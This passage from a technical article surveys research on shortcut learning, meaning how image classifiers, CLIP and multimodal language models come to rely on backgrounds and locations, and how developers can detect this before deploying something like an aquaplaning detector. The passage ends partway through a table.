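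To separate the two skews in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Repeating an image does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but it changes the steps of gradient descent. With both digits and photographs, the networks trained on the repeated images relied more on the cue.

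### Margins and memorised exceptions

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcuts to the cross-entropy loss. This loss keeps falling as the scores for the correct labels rise, which leads a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution. That solution allows very unequal scores, as long as the smallest is large enough.

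In their main experiment, each artificial example consists of 300 numbers. One number always gives the label. Another, the shortcut, matches the label in 90% of training examples but is ten times as large. The rest are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. On a test set in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored less than 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right for about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others, which works out to about 36% overall.

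The shortcut is ten times as large as the true signal, so a weight of 0.1 on it changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the true signal. The shortcut gives the wrong label for about 100 training examples, which the model gets right by memorising their noise. If you square an example's 298 noise values and add them up, you get about 298. If you instead multiply each value by the matching one from another example, the sum is typically only about 17, positive or negative. Weights copied from one example's noise can therefore raise its score a lot while barely changing the others. In a road photograph, the equivalent might be memorising the pattern of gravel beside the car, which doesn't help with new images because their gravel is different.

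The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this failure does not require an oversized model. Puli and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier in this setting can use only the true signal if it must give every training example the same margin. They therefore tested losses that discourage large scores. One dataset was Waterbirds, a collection of bird images in which the background usually matches the type of bird. There, one such loss raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the classifier does worst, from 70.8% to 80.5%. This is good evidence that margins matter, but it comes from only two runs, and the classifier still mislabeled nearly a fifth of the images in the worst cell.

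Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed this loss as a remedy for gradient starvation. It raised their test score on coloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they used the test data to tune it. The network still learned the colour. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, the network scored 9.4%, the same as one trained without this loss. The loss made the network learn the shape as well, and shape usually outweighed colour when both were present.

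### How much of the picture the place fills

A photograph from a wing mirror may contain far more tarmac than spray. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the image). The paper measures bias as the difference between a model's reliance on a cue and that of the statistically best classifier, so a model that relies on a predictive cue as much as that classifier does has no bias in this sense.

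One study used images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, each of which indicated the label 90% of the time. When the circle was made larger, a standard image network relied on it too much. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, the network relied on it too much even if it was the less reliable cue. In experiments with lists of numbers instead of images, linear models showed little bias towards the more available cue, networks with nonlinear units showed more, and deeper networks showed more still.

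Their theory for a simple nonlinear network gives a condition for this. A cue that is both more available and less predictive attracts too much reliance if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is availability and μ is a measure of predictivity. A cue that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28. The less reliable cue therefore needs to be only about 1.24 times as available. But the theory gives only the direction of the bias, and in it the two cues differ only in the ninth derivative of the network's response. It is no guide to how many warnings a driver would miss.

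Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds images. When they made the background smaller or removed its colour, the networks recognised more of the birds shown against the wrong background. This supports Continental's decision to crop the image closely around the tyre, although tarmac may still fill more of the crop than spray.

### Where the explanations conflict

Shah and colleagues appear to contradict Puli and colleagues about margins. Shah and colleagues argue that a classifier with a large margin would use all the good cues, and that networks fail because they end up with a small one. Puli and colleagues argue that the search for a large margin produces the shortcut. Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "margin". Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin among the numbers it computes internally even though a tiny change to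 the image reverses its answer.

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and cannot explain a preference between two equally simple cues. They also found that a condition in the proof of gradient starvation does not hold for their linear example, although the penalty derived from that proof works on that example. The finding is a fair objection to the proof, but it does not rule out gradient starvation in deep networks.

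Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, in turn challenge the idea that margins are the main cause. They study linear networks trained on clusters of images, with a squared-error loss that does not lead towards the maximum margin. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, and the images in every cluster vary by the same amount σ², the final weight for a cluster that makes up a share π of the data is

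π / (σ² + π).

For σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the images gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. When the images in each cluster are almost identical (σ² = 0.001), both weights are close to 1. So the large cluster dominates because the images within each cluster vary, as road photographs do. Lim and colleagues show that large clusters can keep this advantage when the loss also limits the margins.

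Their result also helps explain why Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models while Puli and colleagues found a lot. Hermann and colleagues' theory assumes very little variation within each class, an assumption that Lim and colleagues consider risky for real data. Puli and colleagues' example has 298 dimensions of noise, which the model can use to memorise exceptions.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, also connect simplicity bias with a form of starvation, without treating the network as linear. They consider a label that depends on whether two features are the same or different, so neither feature is useful alone. A third feature, the shortcut, usually matches the label. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The network's scores for most images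 then become so large that learning slows down, and the true signal stays suppressed. As the number of input features grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it does not.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires the share of contradictory images to shrink towards zero as the number of features grows. They have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the signal too, in a separate group of units, but retains the shortcut. An empty cell at a proving ground is closer to the case their proof covers, though real images are far more complicated than their data.

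Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism explains every failure, even in very simple tasks, and the later results support this conclusion. The geometric skew is the most relevant explanation for Continental's support vector machine. Gradient starvation and the statistical skew would matter more if Continental replaced it with a neural network.

### Why more of the same images do not help

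If Continental took a hundred times as many pictures in the same places and proportions, the probabilities would not change. Among images with spray on a public road, the 9 aquaplaning and 49 safe images in the opening example would become 900 and 4,900, and the probability of aquaplaning would still be 16%. The extra images would only make the estimate of this misleading proportion more precise.

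Even when the water is easy to see, more images can increase the reliance on the place. In the geometric example, suppose the new images add fainter borderline cases, with water values of 0.1 and −0.1, to the two plentiful groups, while the safe images from the proving ground stay the same. The weight of the place then rises from 0.6 to about 0.78, and the classifier misses aquaplaning on public roads at water values up to 0.35 instead of 0.3.

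LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a network that trains on new examples at every step. It still fails to learn the signal from a number of examples that would be enough without the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise concludes that scaling up has not solved the problem, and reports that randomness in the data can keep a shortcut dominant.

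A larger training set can help if it includes more images in which the location contradicts the label. The theorem of Puli and colleagues applies only while there are few such images compared with the number of noise values, because the model has to memorise them. If they remain 10% of the training set as it grows, they become harder to memorise and the theorem eventually stops applying. But more images from the Contidrom would not include any of aquaplaning on a public road.

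## How much accuracy is lost when the background stops matching the label?

The loss depends heavily on how many training images contradict the link between background and label. To measure this, researchers need images of every combination of background and label, so that they can vary the strength of the link and keep everything else the same. Continental's images can't be used for this because one combination is missing. Reimers and colleagues ran such an experiment on images of cats and dogs, with fur colour standing in for location.

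### Cats, dogs and fur colour

Each photograph in Reimers and colleagues' collection has one label for cat or dog and another for dark or light fur. They set aside 20% of the images in each of the four combinations for testing and built eleven training sets from the rest. In the first set, every dog was light and every cat was dark. They raised the share of dark dogs and light cats by ten percentage points from each set to the next, until every dog was dark and every cat was light. All eleven sets were the same size, just under 2,500 images, so differences in accuracy come from the mix of images, not their number.

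The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. Developers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains thousands of dog pictures, so Reimers and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The two middle columns below give its test accuracy, averaged over three runs, without any bias correction.

| Training images in which fur colour fits the pattern | Pattern: light dogs, dark cats | Pattern: dark dogs, light cats | Simple calculation |
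|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 60% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 85.2% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| 100% | 62.7% | 61.2% | 50.0% |

When the background matched the label in up to 70% of training images, the network lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy. At 90%, it lost 5.9 points with one pattern and 8.6 with the other. The largest drop, another 16 to 17 points, came between 90% and 100%, when no contradictory images remained.

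The last column shows that a classifier needs no special defect to produce a curve of this shape. Suppose the network computes a score for the animal's shape, and the scores for each species follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier example with spray. To reach 85.9% from shape alone, the two averages must lie d = 2.15 standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the network reads fur colour perfectly and combines it with shape in the way that gives the fewest training errors. If fur colour fits the pattern in a share p of the images, it moves the threshold for the shape score by

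s = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d.

The accuracy on a balanced test set is then

½ Φ(d/2 + s) + ½ Φ(d/2 − s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The first half of the formula covers animals whose fur fits the training pattern, and the second half covers the others. While the link is weak, the threshold barely moves, and the gain on one half nearly cancels the loss on the other. At 90%, the classifier is right for 98% of the animals that fit the pattern but only 52% of those that don't. As p approaches 100%, s grows without limit, and the classifier follows fur colour alone.

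The real network scored higher than the calculation predicted at every strength of the link. It may have detected fur colour imperfectly, since real fur isn't simply dark or light, or it may have retained some information about shape that the training images did not require. At 100%, species and fur colour always matched in the training set, yet the network still scored above 60%.

That average doesn't show which animals the network got wrong. If the test set contains equal numbers of animals that fit the pattern and animals that don't, and the network was right for 95% of the first group, an overall accuracy of 62.7% means it was right for only about 30% of the second. Reimers and colleagues call their test set unbiased but don't report how many images it has for each combination of species and fur colour. Taking a fifth of the images from each combination makes fur colour independent of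 species only if it was already independent in the whole collection. Their remedy, a penalty during training, changed each of the eleven accuracies by less than two percentage points.

Continental's training set doesn't match any one row of the table. Safe images from the Contidrom contradict the link between place and label, but no aquaplaning image does. For aquaplaning, the class that matters most, the data therefore resemble the bottom row, where a handful of contradictory images would help more than in any other row.

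### Earlier experiments with real backgrounds

Unlike fur, a location is not part of the animal being classified. Experiments on real backgrounds go back to at least 2018, when *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, tested classifiers trained on pictures from wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one spot, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. The classifiers made many more mistakes at sites absent from the training data. The test is realistic, but like the one with New York's roadside cameras, it does not separate the effect of the unfamiliar background from that of the site's own mix of classes.

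The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the background more selectively. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the usual training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the test, researchers compare accuracy across all four combinations of bird type and background. The 70.8% that Puli and colleagues reported for ordinary training is the accuracy on the worst of these combinations. The design changes the scene without changing the species, but a pasted bird can look odd in any setting.

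*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of the background's class from the effect of editing the image. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. The researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another image of the same class, so an insect might appear on a leaf from a different insect photograph. They also pasted it onto a background from an image of a randomly chosen class. Both versions contain cut-and-paste marks, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

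For five networks trained on all of ImageNet, this difference was 6 to 14 percentage points. For five trained on only the nine classes, it was 13 to 22 points. The largest drop in accuracy was from 76.2% to 54.2%. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks relied less on backgrounds. In preliminary checks, neither the larger number of images nor the finer classes accounted for it.

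One ImageNet network scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on objects pasted onto a background of the same class, and 76.3% on objects pasted onto a random background. Cutting and pasting alone lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and the mismatched background lowered it by another 6.0. Without the same-class images as a control, the background would have appeared to account for the full 19.9-point drop.

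Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds carry real information about the class, at least within ImageNet. Among the networks trained on the nine classes, the more accurate ones were slightly better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet lost less accuracy when the background didn't match the label. A network can evidently recognise a place and still classify the image by its object.

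For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. That figure is a worst case, because nobody picks the background to fool the network in ordinary use, such as driving. The gap of 6 to 22 points is the better guide to ordinary use.

### Models pretrained on the web

All these networks learned from labels that people had assigned, whereas CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. It turns each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest phrase. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP receives no training images for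 the task. Any link between class and background must therefore come from the web pairs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested whether links between background and label affect CLIP's accuracy. Their CounterAnimal dataset contains natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with backgrounds labelled by hand. For each animal, they chose one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. They then tested 21 versions of CLIP, which differed in size and training data, and all were less accurate on the harder backgrounds, by 9.4 to 30.2 percentage points.

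The model used to select the photographs had the largest drop. Choosing the best and worst backgrounds for one model exaggerates its drop, because some of the difference between them is due to chance. Wang and colleagues therefore left out models with the same architecture or training data when they compared sizes. The selection also explains why networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP did. Wang and colleagues built the dataset to expose CLIP's weaknesses, just as earlier researchers had built theirs around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with CLIP less prone to misleading cues than linear classifiers, on images that include 50 known artefacts of existing datasets. Neither result settles which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general.

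Researchers also disagree about whether the drops on CounterAnimal come from backgrounds at all. Flamingos photographed in the sky are flying, so they differ from flamingos photographed in water in pose as well as background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduces a method to separate such causes. The method groups the parts of an image that CLIP represents similarly, hides one group at a time and measures how much the match with the predicted class declines. It counts an error as background-driven if the parts that matter most lie outside the animal.

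One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. By this method, the background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. These errors were 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each group, so they would explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

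This probably understates the role of the background, because the method only identifies parts of the image that support the wrong answer. If CLIP fails to recognise a polar bear because the snow is missing, the grass may not support the wrong answer, and then the error will not count as background-driven. The background can also determine which of two similar cats CLIP predicts, even when most of the score comes from the animal.

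*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this more directly by masking the background before classification. For two strong CLIP models, the gap between the groups stayed at about 10% and 6% with or without the mask. This is better evidence that something other than the background, such as pose or viewpoint, makes the hard photographs hard for these two models, though it does not show the same for the weaker ones.

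Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, to control the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. One CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

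This average lacks the control in ImageNet-9. An editing model may distort the object or leave other marks, and any errors this causes look like effects of the background. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 15.6% of the errors on these images to backgrounds, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Generated scenes may also be less varied than they seem. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) describes a benchmark with scenes such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, and notes that a language model asked to invent unlikely combinations kept repeating the same ones.

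The most useful result for developers in Agarwal and colleagues' COVAR is that changing the object's scale lowered one large CLIP model's accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the share of its errors caused by the background from 15.7% to 30.2%. Turning, flipping or moving the object did not have this effect on the share of background errors. Continental's tight crop around the tyre would therefore be worth keeping with a pretrained model too.

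### Do larger models lose less?

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger CLIP models are more robust, and *From What to How* found the same. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that size alone does not remove reliance on backgrounds. Three models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs appear in both CounterAnimal and COVAR.

| CLIP model, from smaller to larger | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop | Accuracy on COVAR's new backgrounds | Share of COVAR errors that backgrounds drove |
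|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 59.7% | 16.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 60.2% | 16.4% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 61.6% | 17.8% |

The first three columns of figures come from Wang and colleagues and the last two from Agarwal and colleagues. On CounterAnimal, the drop in accuracy is a third smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. For all three models, the error rate on unusual backgrounds is about 1.9 times the rate on usual ones, so the drop shrinks because the largest model makes fewer errors on usual backgrounds.

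A developer who wants fewer errors on unusual backgrounds should prefer the larger model, but should still expect it to do considerably worse on those backgrounds than on the usual ones.

On CounterAnimal, increasing the training data from 400 million pairs to two billion of the same kind reduced one architecture's drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points, while a carefully filtered collection reduced it to 9.4. With the filtered collection, the ratio between the two error rates was still about 1.9. Agarwal and colleagues also credit curated data with reducing background reliance, but their results support this only weakly. For ViT-L/14, the share of background-driven errors was between 15.7% and 17.1% for all four training collections at the same resolution. For the smaller ViT-B/32, the model trained on curated data had a higher share than OpenAI's original, 23.6% against 14.0%.

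The accuracy lost often depends as much on the class as on the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked the images in each class by how strongly they showed the cues that usually accompany it, and compared 89 models. For a typical pair of models, the accuracy lost on each class had a correlation of 0.69, so if one model relied on context for a class, the other tended to as well. The average loss over many classes is therefore a poor predictor of the loss for a single class such as aquaplaning.

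### Language models that accept images

A multimodal language model answers questions about a picture in words. Many contain an image encoder much like CLIP's, followed by a language model that could in principle reason that a boat in a bathroom is still a boat.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for settings and nearby objects that affect such models' answers. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear beside it, such as a road beside a fire hydrant. A separate detector finds the photographs in which each cue is most and least evident, and the model under test answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present. The program keeps the cue with the largest effect, then repeats the procedure on photographs without the object to test whether the cue alone makes the model report it.

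The results below are for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A later version of the paper added Qwen3.5, which appeared in February 2026.

| Model | Recognises the object, cue present | Recognises the object, cue absent | Reports a missing object, cue present | Reports a missing object, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
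| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent and reported more objects that weren't there when it was present. For the aquaplaning camera, the first error would be a missed warning and the second a false alarm.

These gaps are for the strongest of up to 32 candidate cues for each object, not for a typical change of background. Some of the cues are objects, such as a bird feeder, which LLaVA used as a cue for a bird. As in CounterAnimal, photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the results cannot be used to rank the models, because each model has its own set of cues. The results also show no clear trend between the older Qwen model and the newer one, whose recognition gap is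 smaller on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but larger on a subset of ImageNet (13.8 against 6.7).

Waterbirds allows another comparison because every model uses the same pictures. The CLIP figures below come from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), and the rest come from Hosseini and colleagues.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
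|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 99.8% | 77.4% |

None of these models was trained on the biased Waterbirds training set, yet all of them did worse when the background did not match the bird. Some errors had other causes. LLaVA missed about 41% of the waterbirds even on water, and its prompt listed species it may not have learned. The difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds for the same type of bird is therefore a better measure of the background's effect than the lowest figure in a row.

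Waterbirds scores also vary with the version of a model. CLIP's worst cell here is 70.1%, but *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same general type. The paper's version of CLIP was trained on a different, publicly available dataset, and the class descriptions may also have been worded differently.

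In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading association seemed to explain. For each of these, the researchers generated pictures with and without the suspected cue, and kept the case only if at least one of three models did clearly worse when the cue was present. This left 124 cases, including one in which a model takes a person to be wet because there is a lake nearby.

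Fifteen models then answered the original 124 questions. The best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are weak evidence of how often such failures occur, because Yang and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The 124 cases make up about 1% of its errors. Such failures probably account for a larger share, because the filters were strict. Most of the cases also don't concern backgrounds, since 70% involve objects that usually occur together or a conspicuous object that draws attention from the one in question.

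The percentages are for the versions tested, most of which date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models they supplied.

Warning a model about misleading cues seems to help with only one kind of error. In Yang and colleagues' test, a warning raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% and the scores of two smaller models by about 14 points each. Hosseini and colleagues found no instruction that closed the recognition gap. When they gave Llama a list of likely cues, it less often reported an object that wasn't there when a cue was present (4.8% instead of 11.0%), but it also recognised fewer real objects. Its accuracy on those fell from 95.1% to 73.3% with the cue and from 84.7% to 63.2% without it. The two papers are consistent if a warning makes a model discount a cue that it sees, because a model that misses an object when the usual setting is absent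 has no cue to discount.

A background can mislead a model even when it has no connection with the correct answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count parts in altered images of familiar things, such as the legs of a five-legged puma. Removing the background raised their accuracy by 21 points. Perhaps a natural setting makes it easier for a model to recognise a puma and answer from memory that pumas have four legs.

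### Training a pretrained model on biased images

Developers rarely use a pretrained model unchanged. For aquaplaning, they might keep CLIP's encoder and train a new classifier on its embeddings of the images from the Contidrom. The evidence mostly suggests that this can bring back the reliance on location, but it is more limited than the evidence on pretrained models alone.

*Spuriosity Rankings* measures effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on images with few of the usual cues to the accuracy predicted from its results on images with many. Effective robustness fell significantly when the researchers used ImageNet to train a linear classifier on top of CLIP's unchanged encoder. The embeddings stayed the same, so the drop must come from how the new classifier used them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial misleading features and found that learning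 from captions protected it no more than ordinary training with labels.

Zaazou and Thomas offer a possible reason. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes and compared the embedding of each scene with the sum of the separate embeddings of its object and its background. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction. The average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with about 0.72 to 0.75 for networks of a similar size that had learned from ImageNet labels. If an embedding z is roughly v_object + v_background, a linear classifier with weights w computes

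w · z ≈ w · v_object + w · v_background.

This is the classifier from the earlier example, which adds a score for the spray to a score for the place. Nothing in the encoder prevents the place score from becoming large if that helps classify the training images.

The similarity scores may exaggerate how neatly the two parts separate. Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural images all lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have similar embeddings. If any two images had a similarity of 0.8, the measure would give 0.84 without any special relation between a scene and its parts. The scores still fit with results from Hosseini and colleagues, which show that the image encoder alone is enough to produce the bias. When they trained simple classifiers directly on an encoder's output, the average gap between images with and without the strongest cue was about 6 points, about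 the same as for the complete Qwen2-VL model, and its size changed with the make-up of the training set.

Further training can also raise accuracy on images with misleading cues while lowering it on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on generated pictures containing a cue that contradicted the correct answer. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on real images with kinds of cue that were not in this training, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. A Qwen model gained 43 points on the real images and lost 14 on the ordinary questions.

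Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene, but the models could also have learned to reject whatever answer the cue suggests, since that answer is wrong in every training example of this kind. This would also explain why they got worse at questions where the cue suggests the right answer. When the researchers mixed ordinary questions into the training set, Llama reached 71.2% on the misleading images and 64.7% on the ordinary ones, still almost 9 points below its original accuracy on ordinary images.

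## How can you tell before deployment that a classifier relies on the location?

A developer who splits one pool of images at random into training and test halves can't detect a location shortcut from the test score, because the label and the location are linked in the same way in both halves. In the first example, the rule "warn if the image shows the proving ground" is right for about 90% of the images in either half. Repeating the split doesn't help, because the pool contains no images of aquaplaning on a public road.

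The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The easier ones show only that a shortcut was available in the training images. To show that a particular classifier uses the shortcut, a developer needs images in which the location changes while the label stays the same.

### Counting the images in each cell

The easiest check doesn't require a classifier. The developer counts the images for each combination of label and location, then calculates how often someone could guess the label correctly from the location alone. In the example, the location gives the right label for 90% of the images, while always answering "safe" is right for 70%, so a classifier can gain 20 percentage points of accuracy by learning the location. The counts also show which combinations have no images.

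The count should include drives, days and cameras as well as places. If 300 aquaplaning images come from three drives on one afternoon, the label also correlates with that afternoon's light. The Finnish dataset has a similar problem because its images of fresh snow all came from one day.

*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that automates such counts for large collections. It tabulates how often objects appear, how large they are, what appears beside them and where people took the pictures. In COCO, for example, it showed that aeroplanes are usually large, because few of the pictures show one in the sky. The user has to decide which patterns matter. The tool also depends on labels from people or other models, so it would probably miss the texture of the tarmac unless somebody had labelled it.

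A lopsided table is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the location. In the experiment with cats and dogs, fur colour fitted the pattern in 70% of the training images, but the network's accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

### Training a classifier on the background alone

Counting shows that the location predicts the label, but not whether the pixels reveal the location. To test that, a developer can remove everything relevant to the label from the images and train a new classifier on what remains. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments of this kind with squares of 20 × 20 pixels from apparently blank corners. On Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset, a network identified the right person from such a square about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On Kvasir,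 a dataset of endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

High accuracy from the background alone proves that the background contains information about the label, but not that a classifier trained on whole images relies on that information, as the results on ImageNet-9 showed.

This check is harder to apply to roads than to faces or animals, because a film of water and the asphalt beneath it occupy the same pixels. If a classifier recognises aquaplaning from patches beside the tyre, it may have used the water, the grain of the asphalt or both.

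Continental's engineers could avoid the problem by training a classifier to distinguish the Contidrom from public roads using only dry images. Since none of the images shows water, the classifier can beat chance only by using the place or something that accompanies it, such as the camera or the weather. The Contidrom images should include the empty basins, whose surface and edges may differ from the rest of the site. If the classifier does no better than chance, there are probably few location cues for the aquaplaning detector to use, though a larger network might still find some.

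For images without a blank background, Erukude and colleagues instead propose transforming the whole image, for example with a median filter or a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. These transformations affect the visible content differently from the systematic traces left by how the picture was taken, so a change in the classifier's accuracy can indicate that such traces exist. This approach seems less promising for tarmac, because its texture is part of the visible content.

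### Naming the source of an image

Researchers have long used a similar test to compare whole datasets. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a support vector machine to identify which of 12 collections an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance, which is 8%. It was right for 39% of the images, according to Laroca, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition*.

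Networks can still easily tell which dataset an image came from, even with newer and larger collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three huge web collections, and it identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy. As a control, they drew several "datasets" from a single collection. The network could then do little except memorise individual images, so its earlier accuracy was not simply due to a flaw in the test.

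It is less clear what the network recognised. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 human experts averaged 45.4% on the same task, while a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. They suspected that the network was using the images' original size. Developers usually resize every image to the same dimensions, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

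To test the idea, the researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to that collection. When they trained the networks on images first shrunk to half the final size, accuracy fell from about 84–87% to 68–72%.

Resizing therefore explains part of the result, but the remaining accuracy is about twice the 33% expected from guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou say their extra step doesn't remove every trace. They also grouped the images by content without using the source labels, and the groups matched the sources for only 47% of the images. They conclude that the collections differ little in content. That seems too strong, because a simple classifier trained on the same description of the content named the source 66.9% of the time. Grouping finds the largest differences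 between images, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss smaller ones that a trained classifier would use.

For the aquaplaning camera, if the public-road images came from a different camera, a trace of resizing would be as harmful as a lane marking. The trace would predict "safe" in training, but in use every image would come from the same type of camera.

A tight crop does not guarantee that the source is hidden, either. Laroca and colleagues used only images of number plates, cropped to the edges and straightened. A small network with three convolutional layers identified the correct dataset out of four for 95.2% of Brazilian plates and 95.9% of Chinese ones. It did better on datasets from fixed cameras than on those from handheld or moving cameras. Laroca and colleagues suspect that programs for reading number plates use these dataset signatures, but they did not test any.

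### Holding out a whole location

A more direct check is to train the classifier without any images from one location and then test it only on images from that location. If the classifier has learned what the Contidrom looks like, that should help it less at another site.

The developer has to hold out an entire location. Frames from one drive can be almost identical, so they must all go on the same side of the split. But a second drive past the same spot shows the same tarmac, even on another day, so every drive at the held-out location must stay out of training. The developer also mustn't use that location to choose the crop, set the warning threshold or decide when to stop training.

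Laroca and colleagues show why putting different vehicles in the training and test sets isn't enough. They kept all images of a given number plate in the same set, but still found nearly identical pictures across the two sets because the fixed cameras had photographed different cars in the same position and at the same distance.

Suppose Continental tests its classifier on 30 aquaplaning images from a second proving ground, and it misses none. If the true miss rate is r and the images are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

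r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A perfect score on 30 images is therefore compatible with missing nearly one case in ten.

| Independent images, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
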